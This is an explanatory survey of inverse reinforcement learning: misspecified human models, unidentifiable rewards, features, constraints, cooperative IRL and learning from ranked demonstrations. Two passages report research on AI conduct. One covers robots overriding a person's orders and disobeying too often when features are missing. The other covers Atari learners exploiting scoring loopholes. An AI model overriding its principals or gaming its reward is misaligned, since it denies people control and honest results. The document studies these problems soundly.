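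Potential shaping shows how this can happen with a wrong discount factor. Suppose the researcher assumes γ₁ but the driver's real discount factor is γ₂. The researcher can't rule out any reward that differs from a fitting one by shaping with γ₁, which we can rewrite as

γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

The part in square brackets is harmless shaping under the real discount factor. The last term is an extra reward for arriving in s′. If the discount factors differ by only 0.01, a potential of 1,000 at a junction adds ten points of reward for every arrival there.

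Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measured error in the behavioural model as the KL divergence between the demonstrator's real policy and the assumed one, and error in the reward as the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

If actions are continuous, then for any set of demonstrations there is a possible demonstrator who differs from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small KL divergence, but whose reward the researcher gets badly wrong. For example, a person might pick a number between 0 and 1, where a parameter θ determines which numbers are good. The person is Boltzmann-rational, except that if θ is below 0.001, they are about a billion times more likely to pick a number in a tiny interval around the one recorded in the demonstration. The interval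 can be so narrow that the policy as a whole hardly changes. The recorded choice is then overwhelming evidence that θ is below 0.001, but a researcher who doesn't know about the exception may infer a θ near 1.

Nobody's mistakes are likely to be concentrated on exactly the actions that a researcher happened to record. Hong and colleagues therefore added a condition called strong log-concavity, which requires the probability of each action to change smoothly as the reward's parameters change, with a single peak. For instance, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch to vanilla. Then, on average over possible sets of demonstrations,

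squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · KL divergence of the model

where c measures how sharp the peak is. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the reward. For a wrong discount factor, they also proved that the KL divergence is at most proportional to the size of the mistake.

This seems to contradict Skalse and Abate's finding that no standard model tolerates a wrong discount factor. But Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits the demonstrations best, which excludes the rewards with enormous potentials that produce the negative result in Skalse and Abate's analysis. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases, that squared distance is a poor measure of how much two rewards differ, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish when log-concavity holds. But they note in the 2023 paper that their negative results may not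 hold if the researcher can restrict the possible rewards. A designer who needs to learn one or two numbers is closer to Hong and colleagues' situation, while one who fits a separate reward to every state and action is closer to Skalse and Abate's.

The guarantee can also be too loose to be useful. With three actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, it limits the KL divergence to about 5.5. By comparison, a driver who always takes the same one of three roads has a divergence of only 1.1 from a driver who chooses at random.

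Hong and colleagues' experiments are therefore better evidence than the bound. In grid worlds and in a game about landing a spacecraft, small errors in the assumed model of behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward. Ten people played the landing game, and tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. As the assumed model moved from near-optimal play towards a policy cloned from these people, the inferred position of the landing pad steadily became more accurate. Each of these tasks had just one unknown number, so the experiments don't test what happens when many rewards fit the demonstrations.

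### Telling values from irrationality

Since assuming the wrong bias is damaging, it would be better to learn the bias and the reward together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone isn't enough to do this. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy and contains all of the person's skill and biases. A researcher who knows the person's complete policy π, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, can look for pairs (p, R) with p(R) = π.

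Every reward can be paired with a planner that produces the observed policy π, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces π. So without some assumption about the planner, the demonstrations can't rule out any reward. More demonstrations wouldn't help, since the researcher already knows the whole policy. Whatever policy a machine then follows, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the maximum possible.

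The usual remedy is Occam's razor, which prefers the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Three absurd explanations turn out to be among the simplest:

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Always produces π | Zero for everything | The driver wants nothing |
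| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the driver does, 0 for anything else | The driver never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the driver does, 0 for anything else | The driver always does the worst possible thing |

If a planner and reward fit π, running the planner on the reward produces π, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Each absurd pair needs only the program for π and a few extra lines of code, so its length is close to this minimum.

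A realistic description of a person probably needs a longer program, although this part of the argument is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers affect people's judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description would have to specify the strength of every such bias, and people disagree about what counts as a bias.

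Another result doesn't depend on the conjecture. For any planner p, we can define an opposite planner −p, which responds to each reward function R as p would respond to −R. The pair (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R), and describing it takes only a few more symbols. For example, a driver who wants to arrive early and plans well behaves just like one who wants to arrive late and plans terribly, and a researcher can't use simplicity to tell which one they are observing.

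The result depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the right answer has the shortest program. Adding computing time to the measure doesn't help, because the first absurd pair also runs quickly.

### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour. The researchers call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few would be enough for a machine to infer the rest from data. The standard behavioural models already assume that people tend to choose what is better for them. This assumption rules out the explanation that the driver wants to be late, but it also leads to the errors that Chan and colleagues found.

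Evidence about a person's internal reasoning might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his is stronger, and she decides to call. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because of his confidence. Her action is the same in both cases, but her reasoning is different. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to find out which explanation was right, provided we knew what its variables stood for. That is much harder to know for a human brain.

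Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner with a neural network. They assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks, and also either that the researcher knows the reward for some of the tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal. In the near-optimal case, training starts from a network that imitates an optimal planner. They tested both versions on 12 simulated demonstrators in small mazes, half of them with random noise. The table shows the average reward earned by planning with the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum.

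| Method | Six demonstrators without noise | Six with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, assumed near-optimal | 96% | 48% |
| Network, assumed optimal | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assumed Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% |
| Network, learned with some known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network, learned from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% |
| Network, learned with neither assumption | 3% | 3% |

Learning the planner was the safest choice for someone who didn't know what kind of demonstrator to expect. But networks plan imprecisely, and an exact planner with a slightly wrong model did better for all six demonstrators without noise, five of whom were biased. Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning a bias was small compared with this loss of precision. A better network might change that conclusion, but it would still need one of the further assumptions.

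The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. With an optimal demonstrator, the network with neither assumption predicted 72% of actions correctly in new mazes, compared with 64% for the one that started near optimal. Yet its inferred rewards earned only 3% of the maximum, compared with 88.5% for the other network's. It had learned a planner and a reward that together predicted behaviour well, but the division between them was meaningless. A researcher who judged the methods by their predictions would have chosen the one that was worst at inferring rewards.

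### Goal inference with unlimited data

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a version of goal inference without practical obstacles. A researcher has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano argued that even this problem remains wide open.

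A perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine do what the person would do. To do better, the machine has to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes to leave out. Improving the model's accuracy, the usual goal in machine learning, doesn't identify them. Christiano therefore called the model of errors "the main affair". Writing one down may be as hard as writing down a complete model of human behaviour. There is also no obvious standard for judging it, because human decisions come from a jumble of processes shaped by evolution. The most principled answer to what the brain optimises may be something like reproductive success, which is not what people mean by their values.

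Christiano made an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. The taxi and Google Maps results are consistent with this, although those studies measured how well a reward predicted drivers' routes, not whether it captured what drivers wanted. For tasks with much wider consequences, such as designing a city or running a company, Christiano expected the approach to fail without new ideas.

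## Features and objectives chosen before learning

Besides choosing a behavioural model, the researcher has to decide before learning what the reward can depend on, and more data can't undo that decision. If the reward depends only on travel time and tolls, a pleasant road and an ugly one with the same travel time and toll will get the same score.

### A route that nobody took

Suppose the drivers could also have taken a fourth route, D, but none of the 100 did. The rewards for A, B and C are still 1.95, 0.69 and 0. If D's reward were also 0, about 9% of drivers would take it, and the chance of all 100 avoiding it would be about one in 14,000. With a reward of −3, the chance of all 100 avoiding it would be 61%, and with −10 it would be 99.95%. D's reward is therefore probably low, but maximum entropy IRL finds no best value for it, because this chance keeps rising as the reward falls.

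A finite value must come from another source, such as the feature map. If D takes 22 minutes and total minutes is the only feature, the fitted model still assigns 32% of drivers to D. The drivers must dislike something else about D, such as an unpaved surface. Fitting doesn't expose this, because the model's average trip takes 22.5 minutes, which matches the record exactly. Adding a feature for unpaved roads, which only D has, brings back the original problem, because the weight on that feature has no finite best value.

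The other source is a prior. Suppose the researcher expects D's reward to be close to C's, and keeps the other rewards as they are. The answer then depends on how close "close" is:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Most probable reward for D | Predicted share of drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.7 | 1.7% |
| 3 | −3.3 | 0.4% |
| 10 | −5.2 | 0.05% |

These differences hardly matter while A, B and C are open. If all three close, the learner must either take D or turn back, which has a reward of −4. It takes D under either of the first two priors and turns back under the third. The penalty on large adjustments in Google's route planner works like a prior of this kind.

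### Eight features of an answer

For language models, the designer's choice of features has even more influence, because nobody can list everything that makes an answer good. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal dealt with this in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* by choosing a short list and making it explicit. Their method is PARED, for "Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations". It describes each response by eight numbers:

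- a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, which a larger language model gives on a scale from 1 to 10;
- the shares of five topics, which a statistical model estimates from the words in the response;
- the length in tokens.

The discriminator is a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers:

D = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −w · P₂(φ) − b ) ), and reward = log D

Here φ is the list of eight features, and P₂(φ) extends this list with their squares and the product of every pair, making 44 numbers in total. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b. A designer can see from the weights which properties the reward favours, which isn't possible with a neural network that takes raw text as input.

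This simple reward can't distinguish between two responses with the same eight numbers. If one response gives the right year for a treaty and another gives the wrong year, but the helpfulness scorer rates them equally, no number of demonstrations can make the reward higher for the first. Wiliński and colleagues also show that once the learner's averages for the 44 numbers equal the demonstrator's, the discriminator can do no better than chance, even if the responses differ in other ways.

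To test PARED, GPT-5.1 was used to answer 2,000 prompts twice, once for adults and once for children, which gave 4,000 demonstrations. The experiment fitted a separate discriminator for each audience, so that the same feature could count differently for each, and trained a single policy that was told who the reader was. The learner was a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. The experiment set β to 0.01 and refitted the discriminators as the learner changed. A second experiment repeated the procedure with a Gemma model of 4 billion parameters.

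Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each trained model's responses with those of the same model before training, on 400 new prompts per audience. It compared every pair in both orders, and the win rates exclude pairs where the order changed the result.

| Training | Qwen, adults | Qwen, children | Qwen, both | Gemma, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 71.9% | 85.8% | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| PARED | 75.3% | 68.7% | 72.1% | 51.7% |
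| Two scores only | 75.4% | 69.3% | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| SFT, then PARED | 80.1% | 91.5% | 85.8% | 61.8% |
| SFT, then two scores only | 68.6% | 79.0% | 73.8% | 75.9% |

"Two scores only" means that the reward was the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, with no discriminator. This is the most useful comparison because it separates what the demonstrations add from what the scores already capture. When training started from the original Qwen model, the demonstrations added nothing. After SFT, PARED did 12 points better than the two scores alone, and it also beat a method that trains directly on pairs of expert and model responses, which reached 82.0%. On Gemma, the two scores alone beat PARED by 14 points after SFT and by 17 without it. The gains PARED did make on Gemma came mostly from the children's prompts.

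PARED did better relative to SFT when demonstrations were scarce. With 500 demonstrations, Qwen's win rate was 57.9% after SFT, 64.6% after PARED and 65.5% after both. On a different set of prompts, with demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2, the win rate was 71.7% for PARED alone, 56.1% for SFT and 66.6% for the combination. The fitted reward was less useful for choosing among finished answers. When it was used to pick the best of 16 responses from another model, the judge preferred that response to a random one 58.2% of the time.

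PARED's best result may not come from imitating the demonstrations more closely. Wiliński and colleagues measured the distance between the learner's features and the demonstrator's. When PARED started from the original model, it reduced this distance by 69% for Qwen but only 10% for Gemma. In the run that reached 85.8%, however, the distance was already small after SFT, and PARED roughly tripled it. That result may instead reflect qualities that both the judge and the helpfulness scorer favour. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that a single AI judge may have rewarded style or length, and that their confidence intervals don't cover variation between training runs. Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations all came from AI systems, so the results don't show how well eight features would capture what human experts do.

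Designers can also leave something out of the feature map deliberately. The learner could exploit length, and Wiliński and colleagues note that VARL, the method in *Right in the Right Way*, trained more stably on summarised features than on whole stories.

### Letting a language model choose what to ignore

A robot's sensors usually record far more than a task depends on. If a person guides a robot arm around a laptop a few times, the arm may happen to pass close to the person each time, and a flexible reward function fitted to those demonstrations may reward being near the person instead of avoiding the laptop. More demonstrations would separate the two explanations, but they take effort to collect. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses the person's spoken or written instruction to rule out some explanations.

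Their robot carries a mug of coffee past a table, a laptop and a person. The state is a list of 19 numbers: three for the position of the robot's hand, nine for its orientation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table. Given the instruction "Stay away from the laptop", the language model GPT-4o marks which of these numbers matter. The list of marks is called a mask. Training then combines two aims:

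total loss = IRL loss + λ · mask loss

mask loss = Σ | r(s with number j changed) − r(s) |

The IRL loss is the standard maximum entropy IRL loss. The second sum runs over the recorded states and over every number j that the mask marks as irrelevant. For each pair, training adds random noise to that number alone and penalises any resulting change in the reward. λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to fitting the demonstrations.

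With a penalty, the reward can still use a number that the language model masked by mistake, if the demonstrations support it strongly enough. Setting masked numbers to zero would be simpler, but such a mistake would then remove something the reward needs.

Instructions are often vague. *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* (Shipps, 2026) describes the intended user as someone on a video call who wants a robot arm to bring coffee without crossing the laptop, and who doesn't want to spell this out. If the person only says "Stay away", GPT-5 compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstration bends around the laptop, GPT-5 can complete the instruction as "Stay away from the laptop".

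Hwang and colleagues simulated people who liked, disliked or ignored each of five things, such as closeness to the laptop and the tilt of the mug, giving 242 possible sets of preferences. They tested whether the learned reward picked the better of two new movements. An earlier method, which gives the instruction to the reward network but uses no mask, needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to do as well as theirs. Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero required up to 33% more demonstrations than their method.

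They also checked the masks themselves:

| Instruction | Marked numbers that matter | Numbers that matter and are marked |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 79% | 100% |
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Vague, completed by GPT-5 | 71% | 88% |

GPT-5 found the intended instruction 76% of the time. Completing the instructions removed many irrelevant numbers from the masks, but the masks didn't keep more of the relevant ones. In the last row, training pushes the reward to ignore about one in eight relevant details.

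In a test on a real robot arm, two experts guided the arm through 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 sets of preferences. The researchers then used each learned reward to choose the best movement from a set of recorded ones. GPT-4o's masks reduced the true reward lost by a wrong choice by 45% compared with the method without masks, and perfect masks reduced it by 59%. This shows that the learned reward ranks recorded movements well, but it is weaker evidence about movements that a robot would find by searching for a high reward.

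The language model can only choose from the 19 numbers. If someone puts a glass of water on the table, the state doesn't include its position, so the reward is the same whether or not the arm knocks it over. Masked IRL automates the choice of which measurements matter for a task, but the designer still decides what to measure.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Designers who write a reward by hand face the same limit, because they consider only the situations they expect. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* that a robot should treat a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants. The reward is good evidence for the setting the designer had in mind but weak evidence for others.

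In one example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target, preferring dirt paths to grass. Her test map contains only dirt and grass, but the robot is later used on a map with lava. The reward gives lava neither a penalty nor a bonus, so a robot that takes it literally drives straight across. But a reward with a large penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on Alice's map, and so would one with a bonus. The robot should therefore consider all three rewards possible.

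The assumption behind this is that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the design setting:

P(written reward | true weights w) ∝ exp( α · w · φ̃ )

Here φ̃ is the average total of each feature when the robot follows the written reward on the designer's map, and α measures how reliable the designer is. Combining this with a prior over w gives a posterior, as in Bayesian IRL. Calculating the posterior exactly requires comparing the written reward with every other reward Alice could have written, and solving a planning problem for each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated it by having the robot follow the written reward on the designer's map, treating the result as α expert demonstrations, and running maximum entropy IRL on them.

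A robot that is uncertain about the reward for lava may still drive across it. Suppose it samples three weights for lava from its posterior and gets −5, 0 and 5. Their average is zero, so a robot that maximises average reward has no reason to take a detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot plan for the worst of the sampled rewards, which makes a detour worthwhile. In simulated maps where 5% of the squares were lava, this robot entered lava far less often than one that took its given reward function literally. The disadvantage is that it avoids everything unfamiliar, even something valuable such as gold.

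In a harder version, the robot could avoid lava even without a feature for it. Each square produced 50 sensor readings, and Alice's reward was a weighted sum of them, fitted to samples of dirt, grass and the target. Lava produced unusual readings, and the plausible rewards gave those readings different values. The method worked less well when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. If the classifier labels a lava square as a target, every plausible reward is computed as if the square were a target, so the values differ less and the robot has less sign that the square is unfamiliar.

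Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that the method can't perform well unless the prior assigns some probability to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each square, for example, a weighted sum of them probably couldn't express what Alice wants. The robot's uncertainty about the reward is limited to the weights on the features it has.

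### Fixing the reward and learning the constraints

Designers sometimes know the objective but not the rules people follow while pursuing it. A delivery company knows it wants short trips, but its drivers may be the only ones who know which roads are too narrow for a van. In inverse constrained reinforcement learning, the researcher fixes the reward and infers constraints from the demonstrations. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the constraint as the "do not do that" part. The learner then obeys the constraint while maximising the given reward.

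The basic method changes the maximum entropy rule so that forbidden paths have a probability of zero and the others share the rest:

P(path) = exp( r(path) ) / Z for allowed paths, and 0 for forbidden ones

This makes the absence of drivers on route D evidence that the route is forbidden. Suppose the researcher fixes the reward at −0.15 per minute. Forbidding D redistributes its predicted 32% share among the other routes, which makes each recorded trip 1.47 times as probable and the full record of 100 trips about 5 × 10¹⁶ times as probable. Forbidding an unused route that takes an hour would make the record only about 17% more probable, because hardly anyone would take that route even if it were allowed.

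Forbidding a path that no driver used never makes the recorded drives less probable, so without some limit the method would forbid everything the drivers didn't do. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual remedy, which is to penalize each extra constraint. This keeps only the constraints that explain why people gave up an option that looked better. Even so, different constraints can explain the same demonstrations equally well. For example, a driver who goes around a block might be avoiding the whole block or one junction in it.

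Learning a constraint can lead to different behaviour from learning a penalty, even when both explain the demonstrations. Liu and colleagues give an example with two paths. The shorter path goes through a certain place and earns 10, and the other avoids it and earns 9, yet the expert always takes the second. A ban on the place explains this choice, and so does a penalty of 1.5 for entering it. If the second path earns only 8 on a new map, a learner that inferred the ban still takes it, but a learner that inferred the penalty takes the shorter path, which earns 8.5 after the penalty, and enters the place that the expert always avoided.

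Which of these is right depends on why the expert avoided the place. A ban is right for a bridge that can't carry the vehicle, but on a bumpy road it would keep an ambulance out in an emergency. Some methods allow softer constraints, which limit the average cost of a policy instead of ruling places out, but the researcher then has to set the limit.

Errors in a fixed reward also lead to errors in the inferred constraints. If drivers avoid D because they dislike hills, but the fixed reward counts only minutes, the method wrongly infers that D is forbidden. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) argues that assuming a known reward is often unrealistic, and introduces a method that infers constraints without one. The paper proves that this method is safe and shows that no such proof is possible for a learner that relies on IRL alone. Most research still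 fixes the reward because otherwise many combinations of rewards and constraints fit the same demonstrations.

### Can a robot keep learning its way out?

In the methods above, learning usually stops before the machine starts work. A robot that stays uncertain and keeps learning from the people around it might seem safer. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this idea as a two-player game in which a person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. The robot starts with a prior over θ and updates it by watching what the person does.

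The person and the robot both benefit when the robot learns, so the person has a reason to teach. In one example, they make paperclips and staples. The person can make two items, and the robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52, a person working alone would make two paperclips, which are worth slightly more. If the robot expects this and initially considers all values of θ equally likely, it can infer only that θ is above 0.5. Its average estimate is then 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. The person does better to make one of each, which loses 0.04 but can lead the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50. An ordinary IRL method would lead the robot to the wrong conclusion here, because it assumes the person is trying to produce as much value as possible alone.

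However, θ represents only the relative value of paperclips and staples. A person who wants pens cannot show this by making paperclips or staples. If the robot initially gives a value of θ zero probability, that probability stays at zero whatever the person does. Further observation can even make the robot more confident of something false. For example, someone who wants pens and picks between paperclips and staples at random looks very much like someone who values both equally.

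A much larger set of candidate goals helps only if the goals vary in the right way. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft without being told what the house should look like. The task has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. In simulations with houses it had never seen, the assistant placed about 27% of the goal structure and reduced the simulated player's building actions from about 200 to 158. It also learned from corrections, lowering the rest of a wall that was too high after a player removed a block from it.

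But each of those goals is an arrangement of blocks, and the reward is +1 for each correct change and −1 for each wrong one. None of the 10⁴⁰⁰ candidates includes the preference of a player who enjoys building the roof and wants the assistant to leave it alone. If the player repeatedly removed the assistant's roof, the assistant would have to conclude that the player wanted a different roof.

### Missing features and extra ones

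In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) measured what happens when a robot that keeps learning has the wrong features. In their simulations, a person gives the robot a series of orders, some of them mistaken. The robot estimates the person's reward function from all the orders so far, then takes the action that is best under that estimate, even if it differs from the latest order.

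With the right features, such a robot eventually does better than one that always obeys, because it learns to ignore the person's mistakes. If some features are missing, it can do worse than an obedient robot, and it disobeys more often than it should. Extra, irrelevant features do much less harm. They make the robot more obedient at first, but with enough orders it still learns to act as well as possible.

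A robot's features may leave it with no reward function that explains a reasonable order. Suppose a coffee robot can add zero, one or two spoons of sugar, and scores each drink by multiplying the number of spoons by a weight. Two spoons are best if the weight is positive, and none is best if it is negative. No weight makes one spoon the single best choice, so a robot that acts on its estimate of the weight can't learn to prefer one spoon, even when a person orders it. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot of this kind never follows an order that no candidate reward makes best.

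Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features. This seems to conflict with the motivation for Masked IRL, that learning a reward from too many inputs gives the wrong result, but the data differ. Milli and colleagues drew every feature independently at random in each round, so an irrelevant feature could never stay correlated with a relevant one for long. In a few demonstrations by one person in one room, it can stay correlated throughout. Extra features are therefore safer if the robot will keep receiving varied feedback, and riskier if it has to learn from a small record and then act alone.

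Milli and colleagues also found a way for a robot to detect missing features. When the robot estimates a reward from a single order, that order should nearly always be the best action under the estimate, since no other evidence conflicts with it. (As with route D, the best-fitting reward after one order is infinite, so the robot has to cap its size.) The robot therefore obeys its first ten orders and checks how often an order is best under a reward fitted to that order alone. Unless this is nearly always the case, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, the check improved the results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

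Researchers have applied a related idea to robot arms that people correct by pushing. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), the robot learns less from a push that none of its candidate rewards explains well. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) extends this method to demonstrations and describes two of its weaknesses. The robot can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of the person's behaviour. And if the set of candidate rewards is very flexible, one of them may fit the behaviour fairly well for the wrong reasons, so the robot treats the remaining mismatch as noise.

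In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) fill gaps in the list of candidate goals by updating it during a conversation. A shopper might start with "buy cake ingredients", then ask for a vanilla cake for 12 people, and later mention that it can't contain dairy. After each exchange, a language model proposes new goals and removes ones that no longer seem likely. It then compares the remaining sets of goals in pairs to estimate which is most probable. In shopping, household and coding tasks, this method matched what users wanted better than relying on the conversation alone, although most of the users were simulated.

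Ma and colleagues' method goes further than cooperative IRL because nobody has to list the goals in advance. But it loses the guarantees that a fixed list allows, and they don't claim that its estimates converge on what the user wants. The assistant also can't act on a goal unless the user mentions it or the language model proposes it.

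## Whether a learner can surpass its demonstrators

A learner could go beyond its demonstrator in three ways. It could do the same task better, like a self-driving car that makes the driver's usual trip in less time. It could pursue the driver's goal somewhere the driver never went, such as another city. Or it could acquire a goal the driver never showed, such as staying on the motorway for its own sake. There is good evidence that learners can do the same task better, but they need information besides the demonstrations. Learners succeed in pursuing the same goal in unfamiliar situations only some of the time, and when they fail, they often end up with a goal nobody intended.

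### Why matching aims at equality

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm matches the demonstrator's feature expectations, which keeps the learner's return close to the demonstrator's. The learner therefore cannot do much worse than the demonstrator, or much better. If 100 drivers average 22.5 minutes when the fastest route takes 20, a learner that matches them also averages 22.5.

A learner that maximises an inferred reward can exceed this limit. Maximum entropy IRL inferred a reward of −0.15 per minute for those drivers, and a learner that maximises this reward always takes the 20-minute route. That is an improvement if the other drivers were making mistakes, but not if some of them were dropping off a child. The mistakes must also be occasional. If nearly all the drivers took the 35-minute route out of habit, the fitted reward per minute would be positive, and the learner would take the slowest route.

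### Saying in advance which features are good

A designer who knows that short trips are better can rule out that conclusion before learning starts. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), assumed that the designer writes every feature so that more of it is better. The weights are still unknown, but none is negative and they sum to 1. The learner then looks for the policy with the largest margin over the demonstrator under the least favourable weights:

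v* = max over π of min over w of ( w · μ(π) − w · μ_E )

Here μ(π) and μ_E are the feature expectations of the learner and the demonstrator. Suppose a driver scores 5 for speed and 5 for safety. One policy scores 9 for speed and 4 for safety, and another scores 4 for speed and 9 for safety. Either policy could be worse than the driver, the first if only safety matters and the second if only speed does. But a learner that picks one of the two at random before each trip averages 6.5 on both features, so it beats the driver by 1.5 points whatever the weights are.

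The margin v* is never negative. By the minimax theorem of game theory, its value is the same if the weights are chosen first, and the learner can then respond with the optimal policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the demonstrator's. To find the mixture, the algorithm repeatedly computes the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy compares worst with the demonstrator. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so when there are many features the algorithm needs far fewer rounds than Abbeel and Ng's.

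Syed and Schapire tested this in a simulated three-lane road, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Learner with the fast demonstrator | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Learner with the bad demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |
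| Learner with no demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm matched both demonstrators' figures exactly. The learner trained on the bad demonstrator did no better than the one trained without a demonstrator, so its improvement came entirely from what the designer had specified about the features. The fast demonstrator did make a difference, because a learner driving at medium speed would have been worse than this demonstrator if only speed mattered. The learner therefore stayed fast and had some collisions.

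If the designer doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature reduces v* to zero, and the learner goes back to mimicking the demonstrator.

### Extrapolating from a ranking

It is often easier to say which of two attempts was better than to say which features are good. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, which fits a reward to demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It assumes that

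P(j ranks above i) = exp( R(j) ) / ( exp( R(i) ) + exp( R(j) ) )

where R(i) is the total reward of demonstration i. This is the exponential rule with α = 1, applied to a choice between two recordings. Training adjusts the reward to make the given rankings as probable as possible.

Suppose three recorded trips took 35, 30 and 25 minutes, and the ranking puts the shortest trip first. If minutes are the only feature, the reward per minute must be negative, so an untried 20-minute route scores higher than all three. The model doesn't require the best demonstration to be optimal. The ranking also rules out a reward of zero for everything. Fitting the reward becomes ordinary classification, so the learner has to solve the forward problem only once, at the end.

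Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games. For each game, they recorded 12 runs by an agent at different stages of its training and ranked the runs by their true scores. The reward function was a neural network that took the screen as input, with the score and remaining lives hidden. They compared short clips instead of whole runs to get more training examples.

D-REX, which Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) introduced in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, does without the human ranking:

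1. Train a policy on the demonstrations by behavioural cloning.
2. Run the clone at several noise levels, where a level of 0.25 means that it acts at random a quarter of the time.
3. Rank runs with less noise above runs with more.
4. Fit a reward to this ranking with T-REX, and train a new policy on it.

The table compares each learner's average score with the best demonstration it was given. The two methods had different demonstrations.

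| Game | Best demonstration, T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration, D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

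These results were striking in 2019, when GAIL scored close to zero on several of the games. But the demonstrators were weak, partly trained agents, and each figure comes from the best of three training runs, chosen using the true score, which a real user wouldn't have. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, D-REX beat the best demonstration by 77%, but GAIL beat it by more.

The highest scores are weak evidence that the reward captured the player's goal. In Q*bert, the T-REX learner found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge, even though its reward tracked the true score poorly. No demonstration contained this method. The D-REX learner exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. In Pong, T-REX learned to favour long games without a clear winner.

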